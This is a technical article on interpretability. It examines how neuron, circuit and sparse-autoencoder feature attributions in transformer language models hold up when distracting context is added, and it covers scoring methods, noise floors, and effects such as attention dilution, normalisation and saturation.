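# Stability of neuron and feature attributions under distracting inputs in neural networks

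## What is attributed to a unit or a feature, and what is a distracting input?

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts, and much of it produces attributions. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the network, or one region of the input, is responsible for a given output. A typical result is a short list of neurons behind one behaviour. Researchers mostly compute these scores on short, clean inputs, but ordinary inputs also contain other material, such as a stray sentence before the question or a second object in the photograph. If the list of neurons changes whenever such material appears, it explains less of the behaviour than it seemed to.

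*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, the words "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and looks for the neurons responsible for "Dublin". If an unrelated sentence came first, such as "The office window was closed before lunch", or a misleading one, such as "My cousin says the capital of Ireland is Cork", the right answer would still be Dublin. Should the same neurons get the credit in all three cases?

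The method of Dai and colleagues suggests that the answer is yes. They hypothesise that differently worded prompts for one fact share the neurons that express it, and they discard any neuron that scores highly for only a few of the wordings. Extending that assumption to the office window example seems natural. The Cork example is harder because the network now has two candidate answers, and neurons that had no part in the clean case may help settle between them. A changed attribution could therefore mean that the method is unreliable or that the computation changed, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the score measured.

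### Units, neurons and learned features

A transformer, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. These numbers are activations, and any single one of them is the activation of a unit. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the earlier contributions in place. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes its state after block $\ell$ as

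$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the initial vector for the token and each $\Delta h_c$ is what one component adds. Some of these components are attention heads. A head takes vectors from several positions, transforms them, and adds up the results with weights that sum to one. In GPT-style models it draws only on the current and earlier positions, in BERT on both sides. The remaining components are feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), which work on each position separately. A sentence about an office window can therefore alter the activations at the blank only by way of attention heads, if one leaves aside that it also pushes the blank to a later position.

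Neurons sit inside the feed-forward blocks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a block as a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w^{\mathrm{out}}_u,\qquad n_u=g\!\left(x\cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_u\right)$$

Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $g$ is a nonlinear function. The input weights $w^{\mathrm{in}}_u$ determine which patterns make the neuron active. The output weights $w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$ are a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Much of the confusion about what a neuron "represents" comes from conflating what activates it with what it adds to the residual stream.

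Researchers define "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the term for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and use "unit" for the rest. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply "neuron" to any single dimension of any component's output, which gives a layer of BERT's base version 768 of them. Under the narrower definition, the same layer has 3,072 neurons, all inside its feed-forward block, and the 768 are units of the residual stream. The reason for the narrower definition is that a nonlinearity acting on each neuron separately makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own, whereas one could rotate the axes of a purely linear representation and lose nothing. In image networks, the usual unit is a channel, the output of one filter across the image, which researchers often average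 into a single number.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units, along overlapping directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a second, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it in this form:

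$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer code $f(x)$, using a nonlinearity $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from that code as $\hat{x}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes with many active entries. Each entry of the code is one learned feature, and its value is the feature's activation. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's direction in the model's activation space (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026). The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) have 32,768 features, eight times the length of the activation vector, and about 50 are active at a time.

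A neuron is part of the network, but an SAE feature belongs to a separate model that the network doesn't need in order to run. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations always has some error, and another SAE trained on the same activations may divide them into different features.

### Responding, carrying information, having an effect

A claim that a neuron "encodes" the capital of Ireland could mean that the neuron responds to the concept, that the concept can be decoded from the neuron's activation, or that the neuron affects the output. These are separate claims, and each is usually measured with its own score.

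For response, the score is a difference in means. One collects inputs with the concept and inputs without it, averages the unit's activation $a_u$ over each set, and subtracts:

$$r_u=\left|\,\overline{a}_u(\text{concept})-\overline{a}_u(\text{no concept})\,\right|$$

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranks units this way. With more than two labels, it sums the differences over all pairs. The score needs no training, only averaging and sorting. But it doesn't account for spread, so a unit whose activation varies widely for other reasons can rank high even when the two sets of activations largely overlap.

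Decodable information calls for a probe, a simple classifier that one trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes

$$s(a)=\sum_u w_u a_u+b$$

and predicts the concept when $s(a)$ is above zero. The score of a unit is the size of its weight, $|w_u|$. Weights are comparable only if the units share a common scale, and Sajjad and colleagues recommend standardising the activations first because their variance differs strikingly from layer to layer. The training penalty matters too. An L1 penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, concentrates them on a few units; an L2 penalty, on their squares, spreads them over groups of correlated ones. The same activations can thus produce two different lists of important units.

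A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that does not respond to the concept. Suppose unit A's activation is the concept plus some influence from the surrounding text, and unit B's activation is that same influence alone, which is unrelated to the concept. The probe A − B recovers the concept exactly. B's weight is as large in magnitude as A's, even though B's mean activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. A probe over many units (multivariate probing) can use this kind of subtraction, but a score computed for one unit at a time will miss it.

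Probes can also succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. To catch this, Antverg and Belinkov compare a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random labels assigned to the same words. Probing researchers call this difference "selectivity". For a unit, selectivity instead means how much more it responds to one concept than to others.

Neither of these scores shows that the network uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues note that a probe's high accuracy is evidence of a correlation. Antverg and Belinkov argue that the information encoded in individual units overlaps with the information the network uses, but is not identical to it. For example, a neuron may become active at every mention of Ireland and still add a vector to the residual stream that has no effect on the network's prediction of "Dublin".

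To test for an effect one has to intervene. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the unit's activation with a constant $c$, lets the network recompute everything downstream, and compares:

$$E_u(c)=M(a_u\!\leftarrow\! c)-M(a_u)$$

$M$ is a number taken from the output, such as the probability of "Dublin" or the logit of "Dublin" minus the logit of "Cork" (logits are the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities). A unit that supports the right answer gets a negative $E_u$. The constant is usually zero or the unit's mean over a dataset. In activation patching, it is the unit's activation on another prompt, such as one asking for the capital of Italy.

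The result of an ablation depends on the choice of $c$. If a neuron's activation is 2 on every input and its output weights favour "Dublin", setting the activation to zero weakens that answer, but setting it to its mean changes nothing. The difference in means is also zero. All three results are correct because they measure different things. Ferrando and colleagues caution that setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no natural input would produce. They also note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the unit had no role. Even so, ablation is the only one of these three scores that provides direct evidence about causal validity, which is whether changing the units identified by an attribution changes the behaviour as predicted.

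### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablation requires one run of the network per unit. BERT's base version has 12 blocks of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, so ablating every neuron takes 36,864 runs for one short prompt, and current models have far more neurons. Gradients are appealing because one backward pass computes them for every unit at once. The gradient of $M$ with respect to $a_u$ is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly.

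Attribution patching multiplies that rate by the change that a real patch would make. If $a_u$ is the activation on the clean prompt and $a'_u$ the activation on a contrasting prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_u=(a'_u-a_u)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_u}$$

where the derivative comes from the clean run. *AtP* (2024) puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for all units together. The contrasting prompt is normally a minimal pair. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, for example, so that little differs except the correct answer. They also point out that the method approximates a neuron's causal role without testing it, and they follow it with ablations.

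The approximation treats the network as a straight line between $a_u$ and $a'_u$. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines the error as the exact effect of patching that component alone minus the gradient estimate. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the leading part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,\qquad \delta=a'-a$$

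with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, and it comes mainly from nonlinearities further down the network. A toy case shows how bad this can get. Let $M=\max(0,\,a-1)$, with $a=0.5$ on the clean prompt and $a'=3$ on the other. The exact effect is 2. The gradient at 0.5 is zero, so attribution patching gives the unit no credit at all. Nor do exact single-unit effects simply add up, because patching two units together brings in a term for their interaction.

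Integrated gradients deal with the curvature by averaging the gradient along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines them for the inputs of a network $F$, relative to a baseline $x'$ such as a black image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the toy case, the average slope between 0.5 and 3 is 0.8, and multiplying it by the input change of 2.5 gives the correct value, 2.

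Dai and colleagues carry the idea over to a single neuron, raising its activation from zero to its actual value $\bar{a}_u$ while they accumulate the gradient of the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_u=\bar{a}_u\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{a}_u)}{\partial a_u}\,d\alpha$$

In practice they approximate the integral with 20 steps. If only that one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{a}_u)-P(0)$, the drop in probability that a zero ablation would cause. Changing many neurons together takes less compute because one set of gradients serves them all, but each neuron's share then depends on the others' activations along the path. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) combines the two techniques by averaging the gradient over ten intermediate values between a baseline of zero and the feature's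 activation, then multiplying by the difference between the activation and the baseline.

When a distractor is added, one must choose which prompts to contrast. To test whether the sentence about the office window changes an attribution, one contrasts the Ireland and Italy prompts, then repeats the comparison with the window sentence in front of both. One can also contrast the clean Ireland prompt with the distracted one, but this measures which units transmit the influence of the added sentence, rather than whether the original attribution changes.

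### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is material added to an input without changing the task's correct answer. Kinds of distractors differ considerably in what else they leave unchanged.

| Kind | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | The office window sentence before the question | The question, the correct answer, and the evidence for every possible answer |
| Competing context | The cousin who says Cork | The question and the correct answer, but not the evidence in the input |
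| Changed format | "Prompt:" before the question, or an extra comma | The words of the request and its meaning |
| Added object in an image | A bicycle next to the dog that the network should name | The correct label, and the dog's own pixels if nothing covers or rescales them |
| Perturbation optimised to mislead | A string of tokens, or a faint pixel pattern, that a search procedure found | The answer a careful person would give; usually also a limit on the size of the change |

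Whether something is a distractor depends on the task. The cousin's remark that Cork is the capital of Ireland is competing context when the task is to name the capital, but when the task is to report what the cousin believes, the remark is the evidence and Cork is the correct answer. Experiments that ask a model to answer "from the passage" need particular care with this distinction.

Labels in the literature do not exactly match those in this table. Mei and Ma, the source of the office window example, use "distractor context" for a competing task that precedes the real request. Their sample sentence is an instruction to ignore a note that the answer may involve bicycles. Such a note is milder than a flat assertion of a wrong answer, and the model is told to ignore it, so a result for one may not hold for the other. One of their format changes requires the model to restate the request as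 well as answer it, which slightly alters the expected response. They also swap single words, such as "Maya" for "Olivia". This edits the request itself, so it serves better as a comparison for small changes than as a distractor.

Text placed before a question also shifts the position of every later token, so a fair comparison has to track the same word rather than the same position. Mei and Ma do this by keeping one target phrase intact in every version of a prompt and reading the activations at its last token.

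Optimised perturbations support a different conclusion from the other kinds of distracting input. Irrelevant sentences can be sampled from ordinary text, and averaging over many of them estimates how stable an attribution usually is. Optimised perturbations are found by searching for a failure, which may be a change in the model's answer or a change in the attribution while the answer is held fixed. A successful search proves that a damaging input exists within the permitted limits, but it doesn't show how often one would occur by accident.

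## How is stability measured, and when should an attribution change?

To compare two attributions, researchers usually turn each one into a ranked list of units and count how much the lists share. Let $S$ be the $k$ highest-scoring units on clean prompts and $S'$ the $k$ highest-scoring units on prompts with a distractor. The top-$k$ overlap divides the number of shared units by the length of the list. The Jaccard overlap divides it by the number of units that appear in either list:

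$$O_k=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{k},\qquad J=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}$$

Two lists of 100 units with 50 in common have a top-$k$ overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Readers who mistake a Jaccard value for the share of units that stayed in the list will underestimate the attribution's stability.

Both measures have a hard cutoff, so a unit that slips from rank 99 to rank 102 counts as lost. Spearman rank correlation has no cutoff. It compares the ranks of all $n$ units, with $d_u$ the difference between unit $u$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties):

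$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_u d_u^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders, and −1 for reversed orders. Most units have little to do with any one prompt, but the correlation still depends mostly on their order. It can therefore be above 0.9 even when there is a lot of turnover among the few units that anyone would report.

If units are ranked by absolute score, as is common, none of these measures detects a change of sign. A neuron with a positive score for "Dublin" on the clean prompt and a negative one on the distracted prompt can still rank near the top in both. Sign consistency, the share of units whose score has the same sign in both conditions, does detect such changes. The value expected by chance is 0.5 if positive and negative scores are equally common, but 0.82 if 90% of scores are positive in each condition.

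### What chance alone would give

Two lists of $k$ units drawn at random from a pool of $n$ share $k^2/n$ units on average. For lists of 100 from a pool of 768, that is 13 units, give or take about 3, and the Jaccard overlap is 13/187, or 0.07. Antverg and Belinkov use this baseline for a multilingual version of BERT. They ranked the 768 units of a middle layer by the difference in means between singular and plural words, and found that the top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 units in common. That is a Jaccard overlap of 70/130, or 0.54, which is too high to be explained by chance.

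In larger pools, the chance level is so low that a multiple of it is a poor summary of stability. Most recent work on stability concerns circuits, which are sets of connections (edges) between a model's components that a method selects as responsible for a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) extracted thousands of circuits from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 such edges. The task was always indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale mainly varied the settings of the analysis, such as the kind of ablation and the output metric. The mean Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level of 0.003 for a circuit of 200 edges, but the median pair overlapped by only 0.04.

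The random baseline also has to match the size of the real lists. Mahale summarised each circuit in a short statement about where in the model the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads, then counted how often the statements for two circuits differed. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits seemed more consistent than discovered ones, because a large random circuit touches every component and so always yields the same statement. With size held fixed, discovered circuits were more consistent, with statements differing in 27% of discovered pairs and 42% of random pairs.

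The baseline should also control for layer. If two methods both favour late layers for some trivial reason, their lists will overlap more than the $k^2/n$ expected by chance. A fair baseline therefore draws as many random units from each layer as the real list contains from that layer.

### The noise floor

Attributions from two clean samples also differ somewhat. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used exact patching to measure the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and with gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation remains after averaging over a few hundred prompts, so small differences in score can change which components pass the cutoff.

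Méloux and colleagues also rebuilt whole circuits from altered data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, gave a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.561 between circuits. Fresh datasets from the same generator gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts, which excluded the subject-verb agreement task, gave 0.799. The bootstrap overlap is probably lower because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, so each circuit is built from less data. The noise floor for a distractor experiment therefore has to be measured with the same sampling scheme and number of prompts as the distracted comparison. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and their own average is well below it.

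Some of the noise comes from the estimator and not from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The standard method uses integrated gradients. Theirs, based on a quantity called conductance, follows the same kind of path in $K$ steps but weights the gradient at each input $x^k$ by the change in the activation $a$ during that step:

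$$I_{\mathrm{cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\right)$$

If an activation changes only in the first tenth of the path, conductance counts only the gradients there, while integrated gradients also average in the irrelevant gradients from the rest of the path. On four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, conductance gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as the standard method's. A floor measured for one attribution method can't be used for another.

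### Designing the comparison

The cleanest design for testing distractors splits the prompts at random into two disjoint halves, A and B. The floor is the agreement between the attributions for A and B when neither has the distractor. The test is the agreement when only B has it. Comparing A with and without the distractor would inflate the agreement relative to the floor, because both lists of attributions would reflect the peculiarities of the same prompts.

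Any added sentence lengthens the prompt, moves the question to later positions and gives the attention heads more tokens to attend to. Comparing the distractor with a neutral sentence that has the same number of tokens separates these effects from the effect of the distractor's content. For "My cousin says the capital of Ireland is Cork", the neutral sentence could be the remark about the office window, trimmed or padded to match. The scores must also come from the same token of the question in every version, because an average over all positions would include activations at the added words.

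The following numbers are invented. A researcher ranks 768 units and keeps the top 100 in each condition.

| Compared with clean A (invented data) | Units shared | Jaccard | Units lost beyond the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean B | 78 | 0.64 | 0 |
| B with a neutral sentence | 74 | 0.59 | 4 |
| B with a competing sentence of the same length | 52 | 0.35 | 26 |

With the competing sentence, 48 of the 100 units drop out. That sounds like half the attribution, but 22 would have dropped out with no distractor at all. Of the remaining 26, the neutral sentence accounts for 4, which leaves 22 for the content of the competing claim. One can also put the result on a scale that runs from chance to the floor:

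$$\frac{52-13}{78-13}=0.60$$

By this measure, the competing sentence preserves 60% of the reproducible agreement and the neutral sentence preserves 94%. The subtraction is rough, because the distractor may also affect units that noise would have removed anyway. Repeating the random split many times shows how reliable the result is. If clean halves share anywhere from 72 to 84 units, random splitting could explain a loss of 4 units but not a loss of 26.

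The last control is to hold out some distractors. If the researcher keeps only the units that stay in the list under ten particular distractors, some will have stayed by luck, so the set will look more stable on those ten than on new ones. The held-out distractors should differ in construction and not just in wording, because circuits seem to follow the form of a prompt closely. Units that stay in the list under nine sentences beginning "My cousin says" may not stay under a forged encyclopedia entry. Wu and colleagues extracted one circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

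### When the attribution ought to change

A large drop below the noise floor shows that the attribution changed, but whether that is a fault depends on what the model did. Behaviour is usually best measured by the logit of "Dublin" minus the logit of "Cork", because a distractor can cut that margin from 6 to 1 while the answer stays the same. The margin needs its own noise floor. The researcher must also attribute the same output on both prompts. If the score instead explains whichever answer the model gave, such as "Dublin" on the clean prompt and "Cork" on the distracted one, the two lists are not directly comparable.

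| | Attribution unchanged, within the floor | Attribution changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour unchanged** | The same units may be doing the same work. A method that ignores the input gives this result too. | The model may reach the answer by another route, the units may be interchangeable, or the method may be unreliable. |
| **Behaviour changed** | The cause may lie in parts the method did not score, or the same units may have different effects. The method may also have missed a real change. | This is what a correct method should give if the added text altered the computation. |

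If the cousin's remark changes the model's answer to "Cork", feed-forward neurons at the answer position may now be active and favour "Cork". A method that still returned the clean list would omit the cause of the error. To check the new list, the researcher can run the distracted prompt with the newly listed neurons restored to their clean activations. If the model answers "Dublin" again, the change in the attribution was correct.

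When a model's behaviour changes but its ranked list of neurons does not, the result is harder to interpret. Rankings ignore the size of the scores, so every score can halve without changing the order. The change that matters may also be in the attention heads, which a list of neurons leaves out. Comparing the scores and patching the heads would show which explanation is correct.

Researchers disagree most about cases where attributions change but the model's behaviour does not. Wu and colleagues conclude from their two groups of circuits that the model uses different mechanisms for different templates, and they doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure between groups of inputs but still work when transferred between groups, and whose representations are interchangeable. It calls this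 "phantom specialization". *Query Circuits* (2025) falls between these positions, because a question and five paraphrases of it gave different circuits that all shared a sub-circuit.

Overlap alone can't distinguish between these readings, because two lists with nothing in common could describe two mechanisms or two samples from one redundant mechanism. Interventions can distinguish between them. For distractors, one would ablate the units from the clean list on distracted prompts and the units from the distracted list on clean prompts. If ablating each list does as much damage in the other condition as in its own, the two lists mostly reflect the same mechanism. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence moved the model towards singular verbs when patched in another. A single example doesn't show how common such failures are, but it rules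 out treating all circuits for a task as equivalent.

### Stable and wrong

Agreement between two attributions doesn't show that either is right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, such as "days of the week". They sampled 300 descriptions with high scores for predicting activations, and found that only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron. They also swapped a neuron's activation between prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is" to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly, and found little or no causal effect. Repeating the original scoring on more text would not have revealed either problem.

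*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of stability with causal validity. The researchers scored the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row computes one output value of an attention or feed-forward projection, so it corresponds to one unit, and setting the row to zero permanently disables that unit. They masked a given percentage of rows without retraining, starting with either the least or the most relevant, and measured perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). If a method ranks rows well, perplexity should stay low when the least relevant rows are masked and rise quickly when the most relevant ones are.

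They compared seven ways of scoring rows (selectors) on five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Four selectors don't use attribution: random scores, weight size, weight size times typical input size (the pruning method Wanda), and mean absolute activation. The other three are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a consensus ranking of those two. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. To measure stability, they computed scores from 8 text samples and again from 128. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 with nothing masked.

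| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Jaccard overlap of 30% masks | Perplexity, least relevant 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830.4 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but removing the rows it ranked as dispensable raised perplexity to 139,874, which is worse than guessing uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Integrated gradients gave a less stable but far better ranking, although the resulting perplexity of 97.8 is still nine times that of the intact model. Ranking by weight size would be perfectly stable under any distractor because it doesn't depend on the input, yet masking the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of about a million.

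LRP also shows how much the stability measures can differ. Its rank correlation was 0.913, but only about two thirds of the rows it ranked in the lowest 10% with 8 samples were also in the lowest 10% with 128.

However, mean activation failed at the bottom of its ranking, not at the top. At 5% masking, removing the rows with the highest mean activation raised Llama's perplexity to 715,000, slightly more than the 653,000 for integrated gradients. Removing 5% at random gave a perplexity of 101 in one set of runs and 5,647 in another, so mean activation did find rows that the model needs. On Gemma 3 12B, masking the lowest 10% by mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while integrated gradients raised it to 57. Mean activation failed there only at higher masking rates. A short list of the neurons behind "Dublin" would come from the top of the ranking, where this audit gives less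 reason to prefer attribution.

The baseline matters here too. Eswar and colleagues kept the number of rows that each method masked in each layer but chose the rows within the layer at random. At 30% masking, this raised perplexity for integrated gradients from 97.8 to 1,301, so the method's choice of rows mattered a lot. For LRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459. LRP's advantage over uniform random masking, which gave a perplexity of 762,286, therefore seems to come from how many rows it masks in each layer, since its choice of rows within layers did worse than random.

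This audit tests stability across sample size, not under distractors. The 8 samples are also part of the 128, so the two rankings do not come from disjoint data, as a noise floor requires. In the check closest to a change of context, Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on C4, a collection of web text, instead of Wikipedia articles. For integrated gradients, the Jaccard overlap of the 30% masks was 0.77, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 98 to 206. For mean activation, the overlap was 0.94, and perplexity rose from 139,874 to 264,304. But changing the corpus replaces every input, whereas a distractor adds something next to an unchanged question.

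## Why does added context change what a unit contributes?

Adding a sentence before a question can change a unit's score because the model's computation changes, because the attribution method becomes less accurate, or both. The calculations below show how large both effects can get, but each covers only one head, one vector or a few units, so the sizes do not apply to a real model.

### Attention dilution

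An attention head gives every token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the target token scores 2 and one other token scores 0, the target gets a weight of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Ten more tokens scoring 0 reduce that to 7.39/18.39, or 0.40. The target's own score hasn't changed, but the head now passes on less than half as much from it.

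*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the target's weight stays constant only if its score lead over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of $n$. In the example, the target needs a score of 4.4 to return to a weight of 0.88. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failure to find the right document as a collection grows to this dilution. A single stray sentence dilutes the weights much less.

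Many heads are also partly protected from dilution because they put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that 55% of heads in an unmodified GPT-2 model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. If we add a first token with a score of 4 to the example, the target's weight starts at 0.117, and the ten extra tokens lower it only to 0.101. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that dilution need not affect a layer's output, since normalisation can scale a weakened signal back up.

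The added tokens also add their own content to the head's weighted average. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely, and found hundreds of neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text. One of them separates Commonwealth from American English, with "Dublin" and "colour" pushing its input one way and "Texas" and "color" pushing it the other. A distractor with American spelling would shift this neuron whether or not the neuron matters for the question about Ireland. Gibson also found that the softmax denominators of these heads are fairly steady within one kind of text but can differ between kinds, with program code as an outlier. A block of code would therefore probably disturb the denominators more than ordinary prose of the same length.

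Dilution changes the activations of everything downstream, so probes, ablations and differences in means can all detect it, and they should. Gradients are less reliable here. In the example, the gradient of the target's weight times its score is 0.21 on the short prompt and 0.48 on the long one, as if the score had become twice as important. But setting the score to zero lowers the weight by 0.38 on the short prompt and 0.32 on the long one. The gradient mostly reflects the slope of the softmax curve, which is steepest at a weight of 0.5 and much flatter at 0.88.

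*AtP* reports the same problem in Pythia-12B, where attribution patching gave low ranks to many keys and queries (the vectors whose product is the attention score) that had large true effects. Its proposed fix recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched key or query and uses gradients only after that step. Very small attention weights also make gradients unreliable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a token with weight $\alpha$ gets substantial attention only once its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A gradient taken at the starting point barely reflects this increase in attention.

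### Normalisation

Before an attention or feed-forward block reads the residual stream, most transformers rescale the vector to a standard size. RMS normalisation, which the Llama models use, divides each unit by the root mean square of them all (leaving out the learned scale factors):

$$\hat{x}_u=\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Normalisation divides each unit by the root mean square of the whole vector, so a unit's contribution depends on the other units. The vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5, so its first unit becomes 1.2. If added context writes 12 into the third position, the root mean square rises to 6.5 and the first unit becomes 0.46. Its raw activation is still 3, but the next layer receives 62% less of it. A difference in means or a probe computed on raw activations will miss this change, but the same score computed after normalisation will reflect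 it. Depth has a similar effect at any prompt length. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller fraction of the input to later layers, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out.

Some attribution methods, such as direct logit attribution, treat the divisor as a constant. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the weights that produce the logits, using the divisor from the original run. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error by fine-tuning GPT-2 models until they worked without LayerNorm, a form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. But attribution patching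 didn't improve, even on the indirect object task, where they expected it to, so its errors probably come mostly from other nonlinearities.

Some neurons affect the prediction almost entirely through the LayerNorm divisor. The last feed-forward block of GPT-2 medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount. They enlarge the vector, so LayerNorm scales down everything else in it. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their means, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the version without LayerNorm didn't change. A neuron like this should matter less when the context has already made the vector large, and its raw activation wouldn't show that.

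### Saturation

Suppose a unit with activation 2 and weight 1 feeds a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose total input on the clean prompt is $z=0$. The added context raises $z$ to 4 without changing the unit's activation. The unit's gradient times activation then falls from 0.5 to about 0.035, a fourteenfold drop.

Ablating the unit lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.12 in the first case and from 0.98 to 0.88 in the second, so the unit's effect falls from 0.38 to 0.10. The unit does matter less to this output in the second case, but the gradient exaggerates the decline. Integrated gradients over this unit alone recover both effects exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts every purely local method as vulnerable to saturation, including single-step integrated gradients.

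Even the real decline may not be interesting, depending on what one measures. If the sigmoid gives the probability of "Dublin", then $z$ is a logit, and the unit adds 2 to it on both prompts. Dai and colleagues attribute a probability, so any context that makes the model more confident can shrink their scores even if each neuron contributes as much to the logit as before. Measuring a logit difference avoids saturation at this final step, but saturation can still occur inside the network.

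Zhang and Wang offer a check that doesn't require ablation. Their reliability score compares the leading error term with the gradient estimate itself:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

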